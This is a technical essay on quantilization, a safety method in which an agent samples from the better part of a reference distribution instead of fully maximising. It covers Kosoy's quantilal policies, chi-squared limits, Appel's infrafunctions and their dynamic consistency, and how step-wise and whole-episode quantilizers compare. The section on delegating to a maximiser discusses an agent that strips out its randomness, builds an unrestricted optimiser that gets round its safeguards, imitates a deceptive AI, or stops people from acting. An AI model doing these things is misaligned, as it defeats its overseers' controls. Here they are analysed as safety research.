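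### The largest ratio as a penalty

Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost has the same form as the reward. Every state carries an unknown penalty *P*(*s*), never negative, and the total hidden cost is the discounted average of these penalties. With *Z*₀ for the reference policy's frequencies, the error budget requires Σ *Z*₀(*s*)*P*(*s*) ≤ ε. (Kosoy writes the budget as η.)

The proof for a single decision works for states too. The average hidden cost is at most ε times the largest ratio *Z*(*s*)/*Z*₀(*s*), and it reaches that limit if the whole budget falls on the state with that ratio. So a policy guarantees a true utility of

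Σ *Z*(*s*)*R*(*s*) − ε × max *Z*(*s*)/*Z*₀(*s*).

A quantilal policy maximises this quantity, and Kosoy calls the maximum the quantilum value. In information theory, the logarithm of the largest ratio is called the Rényi divergence of infinite order. If the agent ever visits a state that the reference policy never visits, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. Copying the reference policy gives a ratio of 1, so the quantilum value is never lower than the reference policy's reward minus ε.

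A designer can cap the ratio and maximise the reward under that cap instead of estimating a budget. The two formulations are almost equivalent, since both give a point on the same trade-off between reward and worst-case cost.

### Why the answer is not a top fraction

The objective looks like the one for a single decision, with states in place of options. If the agent could choose any frequencies for the states, the solution would be an ordinary quantilizer that samples states from the top fraction of *Z*₀. With a budget of 0.5, the boat would spend all its time at the fishing ground, with a guarantee of 10 − 0.5/0.18 = 7.2.

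But an agent chooses actions, and the frequencies follow from them. The boat starts in the harbour and the first step alone has half the weight, so the harbour's frequency can't fall below 0.5.

Loosening *q* doesn't necessarily help. The top half of the reference frequencies would put the boat at the fishing ground with frequency 0.36, in the harbour with frequency 0.64 and never on the sandbank. No policy can produce these frequencies, because the boat can only avoid the sandbank by never taking the shortcut, and the long route alone gives the fishing ground a frequency of at most one third. As with lucky trajectories, the agent can't choose to take only the shortcuts that turn out well.

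### Memory, clocks and chance

In general, a policy may use the whole history, which would make the search infeasible. Kosoy proves that an agent loses nothing by ignoring most of the history.

A Markov policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state and the time. Any quantilal policy can be turned into a Markov policy by averaging its action probabilities, for each state and time, over the histories that lead there. The two policies have the same distribution over states at step 0, and if their distributions agree at one step they agree at the next, so by induction they agree at every step. The guarantee depends only on these distributions, so the averaged policy is quantilal too.

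With geometric discounting, the agent doesn't need to know the time step either. It can use a stationary policy, which looks only at the current state. To get one, we also average the Markov policy's action probabilities in each state over time, weighting each step by how much it contributes to that state's frequency. The old frequencies satisfy the linear balance equations for the new policy, and those equations have only one solution, so the frequencies are unchanged.

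A quantilal policy may have to randomise, because spreading visits over several states keeps the largest ratio down, whereas ordinary maximisation always has an optimal deterministic policy. A quantilal policy also depends on the starting state, while a maximiser can use the same policy from every start. This is because changing the starting state changes *Z*₀, and therefore where an adversary can do the most damage.

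### Solving the boat example

In *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) turns the problem into a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the discounted frequency of each state-action pair and the guaranteed value *V*. In the boat example, let *w*, *r* and *c* be the frequencies of waiting, taking the long route and taking the shortcut, and let *f* and *b* be the frequencies of the fishing ground and the sandbank. The harbour's frequency is *h* = *w* + *r* + *c*.

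These frequencies must be zero or positive and sum to one. Each state's frequency must also equal its contribution from the starting distribution plus λ times the flow into that state.

- Harbour: *w* + *r* + *c* = 0.5 + 0.5(*w* + 0.5*r*)
- Fishing ground: *f* = 0.5(0.5*r* + 0.8*c* + *f*)
- Sandbank: *b* = 0.5(0.2*c* + *b*)

These simplify to *w* + 1.5*r* + 2*c* = 1, *f* = 0.5*r* + 0.8*c* and *b* = 0.2*c*.

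The remaining constraints represent the adversary, with one for each state that could receive the whole budget of 0.5. The proxy reward is 10*f* + *h*, and the penalty on a state is 0.5 divided by its reference frequency:

- *V* ≤ 10*f* + *h* − 0.625*h*
- *V* ≤ 10*f* + *h* − 2.78*f*
- *V* ≤ 10*f* + *h* − 25*b*

(If there were a state that the reference policy never visits, the programme would set its frequency to zero.)

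Waiting earns little, so we try *w* = 0. Replacing the long route with the shortcut raises the reward, but it raises the sandbank's ratio much faster, so we increase the shortcut's use only until the sandbank's ratio equals the fishing ground's. That requires *b*/0.02 = *f*/0.18, or *f* = 9*b*, which gives *r* = 2*c*. With 1.5*r* + 2*c* = 1, the solution is *r* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2. Dividing by the harbour's frequency of 0.6 gives the action probabilities, which are 2/3 for the long route and 1/3 for the shortcut.

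| Policy | Harbour | Fishing ground | Sandbank | Proxy reward | Largest ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Always the long route | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.85 | 3.07 |
| Always the shortcut | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Long route 2/3, shortcut 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 4.2 | 2 | 3.2 |

To check that 3.2 is the best possible, suppose the hidden penalty is 2.4 at the fishing ground and 3.4 on the sandbank. The reference average is 0.18 × 2.4 + 0.02 × 3.4 = 0.5, exactly the budget. The true rewards are then 7.6 at the fishing ground, 1 in the harbour and −3.4 on the sandbank. Always taking the long route earns 3.2, as does always taking the shortcut, and always waiting earns 1. Every policy's frequencies are a weighted average of those of these three policies, so no policy earns more than 3.2 under this penalty.

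The maximiser, which always takes the shortcut, has a slightly worse guarantee than the pilots. The quantilal policy visits the sandbank, the worst of the three states, twice as often as the pilots do, and the harbour less often. A quantilizer sampling from a top fraction would instead reduce visits to the sandbank first. Randomising also improves the guarantee. The best deterministic policy guarantees only 3.15, even if its choices can depend on the time. It takes the long route first and the shortcut after any return to harbour.

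The designer doesn't need a precise budget here, because the same policy is best for any ε between 0.1 and 1.35. Below 0.1 the boat should always take the shortcut.

### How the value changes, and what it costs to compute

The quantilum value is a continuous function of the discount factor, the budget, the rewards, the transition probabilities, the starting distribution and the reference frequencies. It consists of finitely many pieces, each a ratio of two polynomials. In the boat example, the value is 4.5 − 5ε for budgets ε up to 0.1 and 4.2 − 2ε for budgets from 0.1 to 1.35.

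In the proof, a minimax theorem shows that the value stays the same if the adversary commits to a penalty first and the agent then maximises against it. Finding the best penalty is again a linear programme, whose optimum lies at a corner where some constraints hold with equality. Solving those equations gives a ratio of polynomials in λ. There are finitely many corners, so the value is made up of finitely many pieces, each a ratio of this kind. The last piece, which covers λ close to 1, is bounded because the value always lies between the lowest reward minus ε and the highest reward. So if the reference policy is stationary, the value converges as λ approaches 1, where the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

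Kosoy first showed how to compute the value exactly, and a policy to any desired accuracy, in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Shortly afterwards she gave a programme for the exact policy. With 1,000 states and ten actions, it has 10,001 unknowns, far fewer than the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic stationary policies. Maximising also takes polynomial time, so in this sense quantilizing is not fundamentally harder.

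The programme is hard to use when there are many states, because it requires a transition probability for every state and action. A world described by 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states.

### Limiting the average ratio

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a related limit that can work in large environments. They limit the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of the agent's frequency to the reference policy's for each state-action pair, averaged over what the agent does, minus one. They estimate the ratio without listing the states, using a neural network trained to tell the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. They also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward, because a small change in what the agent does in one state can make bad states much more common later. Limits on frequencies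 also did better in their experiments.

They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* under the reference policy. This makes an average ratio safer to rely on than under Kosoy's assumption. Suppose a state has a reference frequency of one in a million and the agent visits it 100 times as often. That adds only 0.01 to the chi-squared divergence, yet under Kosoy's assumption the adversary could concentrate all the allowed hidden cost in that state and multiply the average hidden cost by 100. A correlation restricts squared errors, so an enormous error in a rare state would use up far more of what the assumption allows.

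Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this into a game of the same shape as Kosoy's. Their adversary picks the worst reward function among all those with correlation *r*, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case. If *g* is the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

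*rg* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²),

also in standard deviations, where χ² is the divergence. As in Kosoy's game, the adversary is unconstrained wherever the reference policy never goes.

The two assumptions can recommend different policies. Applied to the boat's state frequencies with *r* = 0.5, this formula guarantees a gain of 0.11 for always taking the long route and 0.06 for Kosoy's quantilal policy, while always taking the shortcut could lose 0.28. A designer who trusts the correlation would therefore have the boat always take the long route, while one who trusts only the assumption about average cost would have it take the shortcut a third of the time.

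### Harm that depends on the order of events

Kosoy assigns penalties to states, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm caused by a particular sequence of events. Suppose the boat's engine overheats if the boat sets out and turns back three times in its first three steps. The pilots do this with probability 1/512. The quantilal policy does it with probability 1/27, about 19 times as often, even though it at most doubles the frequency of any state.

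A designer who foresees the problem can add the number of recent returns to the state. "In the harbour with a hot engine" is then a separate state with its own reference frequency, and the cap applies to it. But each recorded event multiplies the number of states, and the designer has to know which events might matter. For Taylor's trading program, the state would have to record up to a million trades.

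### Hidden states and unknown worlds

The linear programme also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. In fog, the boat's pilot might not know whether the boat is approaching the fishing ground or the sandbank. The formula for the largest ratio still gives the guarantee for any particular policy. But the argument that memory is unnecessary fails, because an agent can't base its actions on a state it can't see, and the programme could return frequencies that no pilot could produce. Kosoy left partial observation and continuous state spaces to future work.

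Her 2023 research agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, considers a related problem in which the agent doesn't know the states in advance but can work them out from the history, and a finite-state machine computes the reward. That setting would allow rewards that depend on order. But the agenda treats this as a problem of learning to maximise reward, and the reward has no hidden penalty.

Unknown environments are harder still, because an agent that has to learn the transition probabilities by trial and error may discover a trap, a state it can't recover from, only by falling into it. In 2018 Kosoy suggested that quantilization might help, assuming the reference policy seldom falls into traps. She planned to combine it with delegative reinforcement learning, her method in which the agent sometimes lets an advisor decide.

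In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the advisor must avoid catastrophic actions and give some positive probability to a nearly optimal one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) bounds the agent's regret, its shortfall compared with the best policy, without assuming that the world has no traps or that it restarts after each episode. Adding quantilization was meant to allow an advisor who occasionally makes a catastrophic mistake. In exchange, the agent would have to match the quantilum value instead of the optimum, and its regret would include a term proportional to how often the advisor falls into traps.

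In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy still describes the delegative method as needing a user who never enters traps, and adds that a later proposal of hers assumes less. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists traps as an open problem. Computing the best plan under uncertainty is intractable even when the candidate worlds are few, small and deterministic. One direction it proposes is to start from a baseline policy known to be safe and let the agent explore only safe actions, in the hope of discovering more. This is a stricter requirement than quantilization places on its reference policy, which may do some harm as long as the average is low. And if the agent considers a rich range of possible worlds, it can establish only approximately that a new action is safe.

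## How quantilization compares with infra-Bayesian decision rules

Kosoy's linear programme requires the probability of every transition between states, which nobody knows for the real world. She and Alexander Appel, of the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't describe their world exactly. Like a quantilizer that follows the threshold equation, an infra-Bayesian agent picks the strategy with the best worst case. It usually takes the worst case over possible worlds, whereas a quantilizer takes it over possible hidden costs. Appel later applied the same mathematics to utility functions and got quantilization as a special case.

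### Worst cases over worlds

A Bayesian agent gives each possible world a probability and revises it as it observes more. The usual guarantees assume that one of the worlds the agent considers is the true one. This assumption is unrealistic because the physical world contains the agent itself, along with people and machines of similar complexity, so an exact description of it wouldn't fit inside the agent. If every world the agent considers is wrong, it can become confident in a bad one.

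An infra-Bayesian hypothesis only has to describe part of the world. Where the agent has no grounds for a single probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the hypothesis allows a set of distributions and the agent plans for the worst of them. The agent still assigns probabilities to the hypotheses and averages over them. Suppose it gives probability 0.75 to a hypothesis under which a bridge holds with a probability between 0.9 and 1, and 0.25 to one under which that probability is between 0.5 and 0.7. If crossing is worth 1 when the bridge holds and 0 otherwise, the agent uses the lowest probability in each range and values crossing at 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. It therefore doesn't prepare for every conceivable disaster, and it can learn from experience which hypotheses to trust.

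*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses an action, sees an outcome and calculates its reward. Each of the agent's models gives every action a set of outcome distributions, and an adversary may pick a different distribution from the set each time. The sets are closed and convex, so they include their boundaries and all mixtures of their members. In one example, a household robot has fixed probabilities for how objects move but a set of distributions for how people behave.

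Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best worst-case reward that a true model allows. In a world with finitely many states and actions, their bound on total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, whereas an earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power of that number. Under their bound, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

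These bounds assume a known reward function, so they don't cover a proxy that leaves out some harms. An agent can learn about its world from the outcomes it observes, but it can't learn about harms that its score omits, so the quantilizer's error budget ε has to come from a source other than those outcomes.

The adversaries also have different powers. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, each action has its own set of distributions, so the adversary can choose the worst case for every action at once. The worst case of a lottery over actions is then the average of the actions' worst cases, so the best single action does as well as any lottery, though the agent may still randomise to explore. A quantilizer's adversary must allocate one budget across all the options before the agent draws.

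If the adversary could see which action was drawn before setting costs, it could put a cost of ε/*D*(*a*) on that action. In the example with five actions and a budget of 0.1, the best quantilizer has *q* = 0.1 and takes the fifth action with probability 0.2 and the fourth with probability 0.8. Its guarantee would fall from 3.2 to 2.2, and always taking the fourth action would be better, with a guarantee of 2.75.

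Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on slot-machine problems. In one test, two arms pay out with probabilities that can change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Randomising would not improve this guarantee, because the same world, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, is the worst one for both arms. The Bayesian agents in this comparison were each certain of one extreme of the allowed range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

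In another test, the arm that gives rewards more often is a trap in some worlds, where it occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds had the trap, a Bayesian agent that assumed only one per cent did had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, compared with four per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian with the correct figure performed the same as the infra-Bayesian. When only one per cent of worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian. These results support worst-case planning when the prior may be badly wrong. They aren't evidence about quantilization, because the infra-Bayesian agent has no reference distribution and every loss appears in its reward.

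A third test, Newcomb's problem, does bear on quantilization indirectly. A predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave an open box containing 1. The agent correctly takes only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. Taking both boxes is worth 11 or 1, depending on what the predictor expected, whereas the proof of the quantilizer's bound assumes that an action has the same hidden cost whoever takes it. If other people respond to the agent's policy as well as to its actions, an action's hidden cost when humans take it no longer limits its hidden cost when the agent takes it.

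### Worst cases over utility functions

Appel's infrafunctions apply the worst case to the utility function instead. An infrafunction is a set of possible utility functions, and its score for a strategy is the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. This score is concave, meaning that a lottery between two strategies scores at least the average of their scores. A single utility function would give exactly the average, but an infrafunction can give more because the utility function that is worst for one strategy may rate the other highly.

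Appel's *Infrafunctions Proofs* also shows the converse, that under a mild continuity condition, every concave score on distributions is the worst case over some set of utility functions. So a designer can start with a way of scoring distributions and ask what doubts about the utility function would justify it.

For quantilization, the set contains every utility function close to the proxy. If the true utility is *V*, the proxy's error on an option is *x*(*a*) = *U*(*a*) − *V*(*a*), which is positive when the proxy overstates the truth. Appel picks a number *p* of at least 1 and requires

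(Σ *D*(*a*) |*x*(*a*)|^*p*)^(1/*p*) ≤ ε.

With *p* = 1, this limits the average absolute error under the reference distribution. With *p* = 2, it limits the root-mean-square error, and with *p* = ∞ the largest error on any option in the reference distribution's support. The utility functions that satisfy the limit form what mathematicians call an L-p ball around the proxy. Appel's theorem gives the worst-case utility of a strategy *S* over this ball as

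Σ *S*(*a*)*U*(*a*) − ε × (Σ *D*(*a*) (*S*(*a*)/*D*(*a*))^*p*′)^(1/*p*′), where 1/*p* + 1/*p*′ = 1.

The best strategy has the form

*S*(*a*) = *k* × *D*(*a*) × max(*U*(*a*) − *b*, 0)^(*p* − 1),

where *b* is a threshold and *k* makes the probabilities sum to one.

When *p* = 1, *p*′ is infinite and the penalty becomes ε times the largest ratio *S*(*a*)/*D*(*a*), which is the strategy's cap. To prove this, let *C* be the cap. The strategy's true expected utility is Σ *S*(*a*)*U*(*a*) − Σ *S*(*a*)*x*(*a*), and

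Σ *S*(*a*)*x*(*a*) ≤ Σ *S*(*a*)|*x*(*a*)| ≤ *C* Σ *D*(*a*)|*x*(*a*)| ≤ *C*ε.

As in the single-decision case, an adversary reaches this limit by putting the whole budget on an option whose ratio is *C*, so the worst case is exactly the expected proxy utility minus *C*ε.

This is the same worst case as before, so a quantilizer is again the best strategy and the threshold equation gives its *q*. Conversely, every quantilizer is a best strategy for some ε. In the five-action example, *q* = 0.1 is best for a budget of 0.1, and *q* = 0.2 ties for best for a budget of 0.12.

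For other values of *p*, *Infrafunctions Proofs* derives the penalty from Hölder's inequality, which generalises the chain of inequalities above. The paper derives the best strategy less rigorously. It argues that shifting a little probability between two options the agent already uses can't raise the best strategy's score, and works out what this implies for their probabilities.

With *p* = 2, the exponent *p* − 1 is 1, so the factor by which the agent raises an option's probability grows in proportion to how far its utility exceeds the threshold. An option three units above the threshold gets three times the factor of an option one unit above it, whereas a quantilizer raises both by the same factor. With *p* = ∞, the penalty is ε for every strategy within the support, so the agent maximises utility there. The table applies the three rules to the five-action example, with ε chosen in each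 case to give a threshold and a guarantee of 3.2.

| *p* | ε | Fifth action | Fourth action | Expected proxy utility | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 4.36 | 18 |
| ∞ | 1.8 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 50 |

The agent's best choice depends on which kind of error the designer can limit. If the average absolute error is at most 0.1, the error on the fifth action could be as large as 5, so the agent should quantilize, with a guarantee of 3.2. If the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1, the error on the fifth action can be no more than 0.71, so the agent should take that action every time, with a guarantee of 4.29.

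The case for *p* = 2 is strongest when the designer fitted the proxy by minimising squared error on a sample from the reference distribution, because the fit also gives an estimate of the root-mean-square error. The penalty is then ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues limit this divergence for state-action frequencies.

The smoother rule that weights each option by *e* to the power of its proxy utility also corresponds to a set of utility functions. Appel had not worked out which set, but it can be derived from a standard formula for the KL divergence. It contains every *V* for which the average of *e*^(*U* − *V*) under the reference distribution is at most 1. Because of the exponential, the proxy can't greatly overstate the utility of a rare option. For the fifth action, the overstatement is at most about 3.9.

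A designer can use infrafunctions without being extremely pessimistic. One commenter on Appel's work suggested giving the possible utility functions probabilities and considering only the worst tenth of them. The average over that tenth is a concave score, so it is also an infrafunction. The geometric mean of several non-negative utilities is another infrafunction, and bargaining theory uses it to find compromises between parties.

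### Errors in both directions

Appel's ball allows the proxy to understate the truth as well as overstate it. When Carey allowed unlimited errors in both directions, only imitation kept a guarantee, because his condition limits only the signed average Σ *D*(*a*)*x*(*a*). In the earlier counterexample, a hidden loss and a hidden benefit cancelled under the reference distribution however large they were. The average absolute error in that example is 2, and it rises to 2,000 if the loss and benefit are both multiplied by a thousand, so any fixed limit on average absolute error stops the adversary from scaling them up indefinitely.

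Carey's condition also defines an infrafunction, but not a useful one. It scores the reference distribution at its mean proxy utility minus ε and every other strategy at minus infinity, so imitating the reference distribution is the only strategy with any guarantee.

Hidden benefits don't help the adversary under a limit on absolute error, so the designer can leave them out and require only that the average overstatement, Σ *D*(*a*) max(*x*(*a*), 0), is at most ε. Every strategy keeps the same worst case, because its cap limits the average overstatement in the same way and hidden benefits only raise the true utility. Hidden benefits can then be as large as they like, provided that the limit doesn't subtract them from the losses.

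A designer therefore only needs to establish the average overstatement. This doesn't help with butterfly effects, because their bad consequences alone have a huge average, so with a realistic ε nothing would be better than imitation.

### Why the agent would keep randomising

An agent with a single utility function never needs to randomise. A lottery can be optimal only if all its options tie for best, because moving probability from a worse option to a better one raises expected utility. This is a problem for safety methods that rely on randomness, because a capable agent that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove the randomness.

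Whether a quantilizer has this incentive depends on why it quantilizes. If it maximises the proxy subject to a cap imposed by its designers, it would gain expected proxy utility by removing the cap. An agent that maximises the worst case over Appel's ball with *p* = 1 makes the same choices but has no such incentive, because it prefers the lottery to any single action. In the five-action example, the lottery guarantees 3.2, while the best single action guarantees 2.75.

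But such an agent also needs a reason to accept the result of the draw. Suppose it draws the fifth action. That action's worst case is 0, so an agent that reconsidered from scratch would draw again. It would also draw again after getting the fourth action, since 2.75 is less than 3.2, so it would never act.

Appel's update rule solves this by taking into account what the agent would do if events had gone differently. For each utility function *V* in the set, the agent calculates

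(the probability of the history it has reached) × (the expected *V* after that history) + (the expected contribution to *V* from all other histories).

It then chooses the continuation for which the lowest of these values is highest. If the fifth action comes up, taking it completes the original lottery, which guarantees 3.2. Switching to the fourth would mean taking the fourth action after either draw, which guarantees only 2.75. The agent therefore takes the fifth action.

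The infra-Bayesian rule for updating beliefs has the same structure. When an observation rules out part of the future, the agent built by Aryal and colleagues keeps the value of that part as a constant and adds it to later evaluations.

With this update, the same observation can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a relief system doesn't know whether a town needs food or medicine. Its set of utility functions contains one that counts tonnes of food and another that counts tonnes of medicine. A coin toss sends the system to one of two depots. From the northern depot it can deliver 10 tonnes of food or 4 of medicine, and from the southern one 4 tonnes of food or 10 of medicine.

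| Delivery from the north | Delivery from the south | Expected food | Expected medicine | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Medicine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Food | Food | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine | Medicine | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Medicine | Food | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the system is in the north. If it would have sent medicine from the south, that branch already contributes an expected 5 tonnes to the medicine function, so the system sends food. If it would have sent food from the south, that branch contributes nothing to the medicine function, so the system sends medicine. In general, the agent concentrates on the utility functions that do badly in other branches.

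A system that ignored the other depot would do worse. In the north, it would send food with probability 2/7, so that the expected value was about 2.9 tonnes under both functions, and in the south it would do the reverse. This policy's worst case, evaluated before the coin toss, is about 2.9 tonnes instead of 5.

By Appel's dynamic consistency theorem, an agent that optimises the updated infrafunction after a history does at least as well, by its original score, as one that switches to any other infrafunction or utility function. This holds for any history in any environment that the agent knows, taking its behaviour in the other branches as given. The proof in *Infrafunctions Proofs* is short because the updated score of a continuation is the original score of the whole policy that contains it.

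The theorem holds the other branches fixed, so it doesn't guarantee that the branches work well together. If the relief system's policy is to send medicine from the north and food from the south, changing its decision at one depot can't raise the worst case above 2. The system has to change both decisions to reach 5, so it needs to choose the whole policy at the start. Appel himself considers this dependence on other branches undesirable. It is also a practical burden, because the agent must know what it would have done in situations that never arose.

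### Delegating to a maximiser

An agent can keep its own objective and still build a system with a different one, and a satisficer has no reason to avoid doing so. *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes a satisficer as scoring a policy 1 if its expected utility reaches the aspiration level and 0 otherwise. This score never falls as expected utility rises, so the paper concludes that a satisficer may always choose what a maximiser would choose.

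An infrafunction's score can fall as expected proxy utility rises. In the five-action example, switching from the lottery to the fifth action raises expected proxy utility from 4.2 to 5 but lowers the guarantee from 3.2 to 0. MIRI reports a related argument from Taylor's paper that maximising can be a very effective way to satisfice but is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize. This difference protects a quantilizer only if its reference distribution gives a low probability to delegating to a maximiser.

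Gillen objects that infrafunctions add little here, because most of the benefit comes from the assumed bound on the error. He calls an agent reflectively stable if it almost never follows a plan that gets round its own safeguards, such as building an optimiser that doesn't randomise. By this definition, an ordinary quantilizer that chooses a policy once is already stable if its error budget is correct. Suppose a rogue optimiser would do harm worth 100 and the budget is 0.1. The probability of building one is then at most 0.001 under the reference distribution, and at most 0.01 for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. Gillen thinks the same argument works over several actions if the agent samples each action from the whole-episode quantilizer's distribution, given the earlier actions.

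Gillen also doubts that dynamic consistency has much to do with stability, since stability concerns only whether the agent keeps its objective. He asked whether an agent that follows causal decision theory, and so judges actions only by what they cause, could also be stable. A commenter replied that such an agent would rewrite itself if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. Gillen conceded this, but said he had meant a narrower kind of stability.

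Gillen's main objection is correct. Appel's theorem compares policies by the agent's own score, so it holds whether or not ε is realistic. Suppose the designer sets ε to 0.1, but one in ten plans drawn from the reference distribution would actually build a rogue optimiser, and the proxy ranks those plans highest. The agent would have no incentive to change its objective, and with *q* = 0.1 it would build a rogue optimiser every time.

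The commenter first suggested that any quantilizer acts as if it believed the bound and should therefore be stable, but doubted this after thinking of a reference distribution that always turns the agent into something other than a quantilizer. Gillen agreed that simply assuming the bound seems wrong, and asked how anyone could establish it without sampling the reference distribution's most dangerous behaviour.

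The commenter had in mind a record of what people do through a particular interface, which would exclude rewriting the agent's code but might include building a successor. Gillen wanted a broader reference distribution, because he expected that including only approved behaviour would limit the agent's abilities too much. Choosing any reference distribution involves this conflict between safety and usefulness, and infrafunctions don't resolve it.

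A learned reference distribution may already contain a dangerous optimiser. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a language model that describes how a good and extremely capable person would carry out a task. Strong selection among the model's answers favours unlikely ones, and some of these may come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant biologist. One commenter noted that the guarantee needs a limit on hidden cost, but the post's author doubted that any useful limit exists. Another commenter defended quantilizers as safer than systems that don't imitate at all, when the training distribution is safe and light selection is enough.

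Gillen thinks infrafunctions could help designers obtain a believable bound. Designers could draw simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and policies, and add to the set utility functions that give very low values to anything outside those boundaries. An agent might learn such boundaries from relatively few examples. It could then work out while planning that building a certain optimiser would lead outside them. If the infrafunction treats a successor's actions like the agent's own, the agent also has a reason to build successors that randomise.

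This benefit depends on applying the infrafunction to histories, meaning everything that happens in the world. If it covers only the agent's policies, Gillen expects no saving in computation, because establishing the bound already requires working out the consequences of most policies. But an agent that scores unfamiliar histories low has an incentive to stop people from causing them, as long as stopping them doesn't itself cross a boundary. Gillen thinks this disadvantage is probably unavoidable, because an agent that has to judge what its successors might do must judge consequences in general, including those of people's actions.

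## When the forms coincide

One commenter in the discussion of Appel's infrafunctions asked whether an agent that quantilizes at every step would behave like an agent that applies the worst-case rule to whole episodes. The step-wise agent ranks each action by the expected utility of the complete history, given how it expects to act later. The commenter found the question difficult and left it open, so we work out an answer from the definitions.

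An agent that quantilizes step by step usually behaves differently from one that quantilizes over whole episodes. They behave the same only if the episodes' scores fit a particular pattern. Which agent has the better guarantee depends on how the error budget is spread over the episode.

### A test for deterministic worlds

In a deterministic world, applying Appel's worst-case rule with *p* = 1 to episodes gives whole-episode quantilization. The agent can carry this out one action at a time. After history *h*, it multiplies the reference probability of action *a* by *V*(*ha*)/*V*(*h*), where *V* is the chance that the reference policy, continuing from that history, produces an episode in the top fraction. A step-wise quantilizer multiplies the reference probability by one fixed factor for every action above its boundary, by zero for every action below it, and by a value in between for the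 boundary action.

The agents agree if these factors match after every history they reach. *V*(*h*) is the same for all the actions available after *h*, so the test concerns *V*(*ha*):

- It must be equal for all the actions that the step-wise agent keeps in full.
- It must be zero for all the actions that the step-wise agent discards.
- One further action may have a value in between, but the step-wise agent must rank it last among the actions it keeps.

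The step-wise fraction after *h* must then be *V*(*h*) divided by the largest *V*(*ha*). If only one action has a positive *V*(*ha*), any smaller fraction also works, because the step-wise agent still always takes that action.

Suppose an agent chooses heads or tails twice, the reference policy makes each choice by tossing a fair coin, and the score is the number of heads. With *q* = 1/4, the top fraction is the episode with two heads. *V* is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 after heads and 0 after tails. The whole-episode agent therefore chooses heads the first time with probability 1/2 × (1/2)/(1/4) = 1, and the second time with probability 1/2 × 1/(1/2) = 1. A step-wise agent with a fraction of 1/2 also chooses heads both times.

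The agents can also agree on a split action. In the earlier example with a bold and a careful action, the whole-episode agent with *q* = 0.1 always started boldly and then took the bold action with probability 0.4. A step-wise agent does the same if its fraction is 0.2 at the first step and 0.5 at the second. It can't use the same fraction at both steps, because the first needs at most 0.2 and the second needs 0.5.

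With three actions, there may be no suitable fraction. Suppose the reference policy chooses among three equally likely actions, then among four equally likely ways to finish. The 12 possible episodes each have a different score from 1 to 12, and *q* is 7/12, so the top fraction is the seven episodes that score 6 or more.

| First action | Scores of its four episodes | Chance of the top fraction | Probability under the whole-episode agent |
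|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 10, 9, 7 | 1 | 4/7 |
| B | 11, 8, 3, 2 | 1/2 | 2/7 |
| C | 6, 5, 4, 1 | 1/4 | 1/7 |

*V* at the start is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 7/12, and dividing each action's contribution to this sum by 7/12 gives the last column. A step-wise quantilizer can't produce these probabilities. If it gives C any probability, A and B both lie above the boundary, and they must have equal probabilities because their reference probabilities are equal.

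The whole-episode agent also scores higher, with an average of 9. A step-wise agent with the same cap over the episode averages 8 if it quantilizes only the first choice, and about 8.2 if it quantilizes only the second.

Most scores that add up over several steps fail the test. If the agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and quantilizes the pair with *q* = 1/8, their sum must be at least 1.5. The chance of reaching that sum is 0.1 if the first number is 0.6, and 0.4 if it is 0.9. The agent is therefore four times as likely to start near 0.9 as near 0.6, whereas a step-wise quantilizer that kept both numbers would be equally likely to choose either.

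### Where the ranking goes wrong

The agents can also disagree because they rank actions differently. If the step-wise agent ranks an action by what the reference policy would do next, it may discard the only action that can lead to the best episodes. Ranking actions by how the agent itself would continue mostly avoids this problem. If the agent continues like the whole-episode quantilizer after every action worth keeping, each of those actions leads to scores at or above the top fraction's threshold, while every episode that begins with a discarded action scores at or below that threshold.

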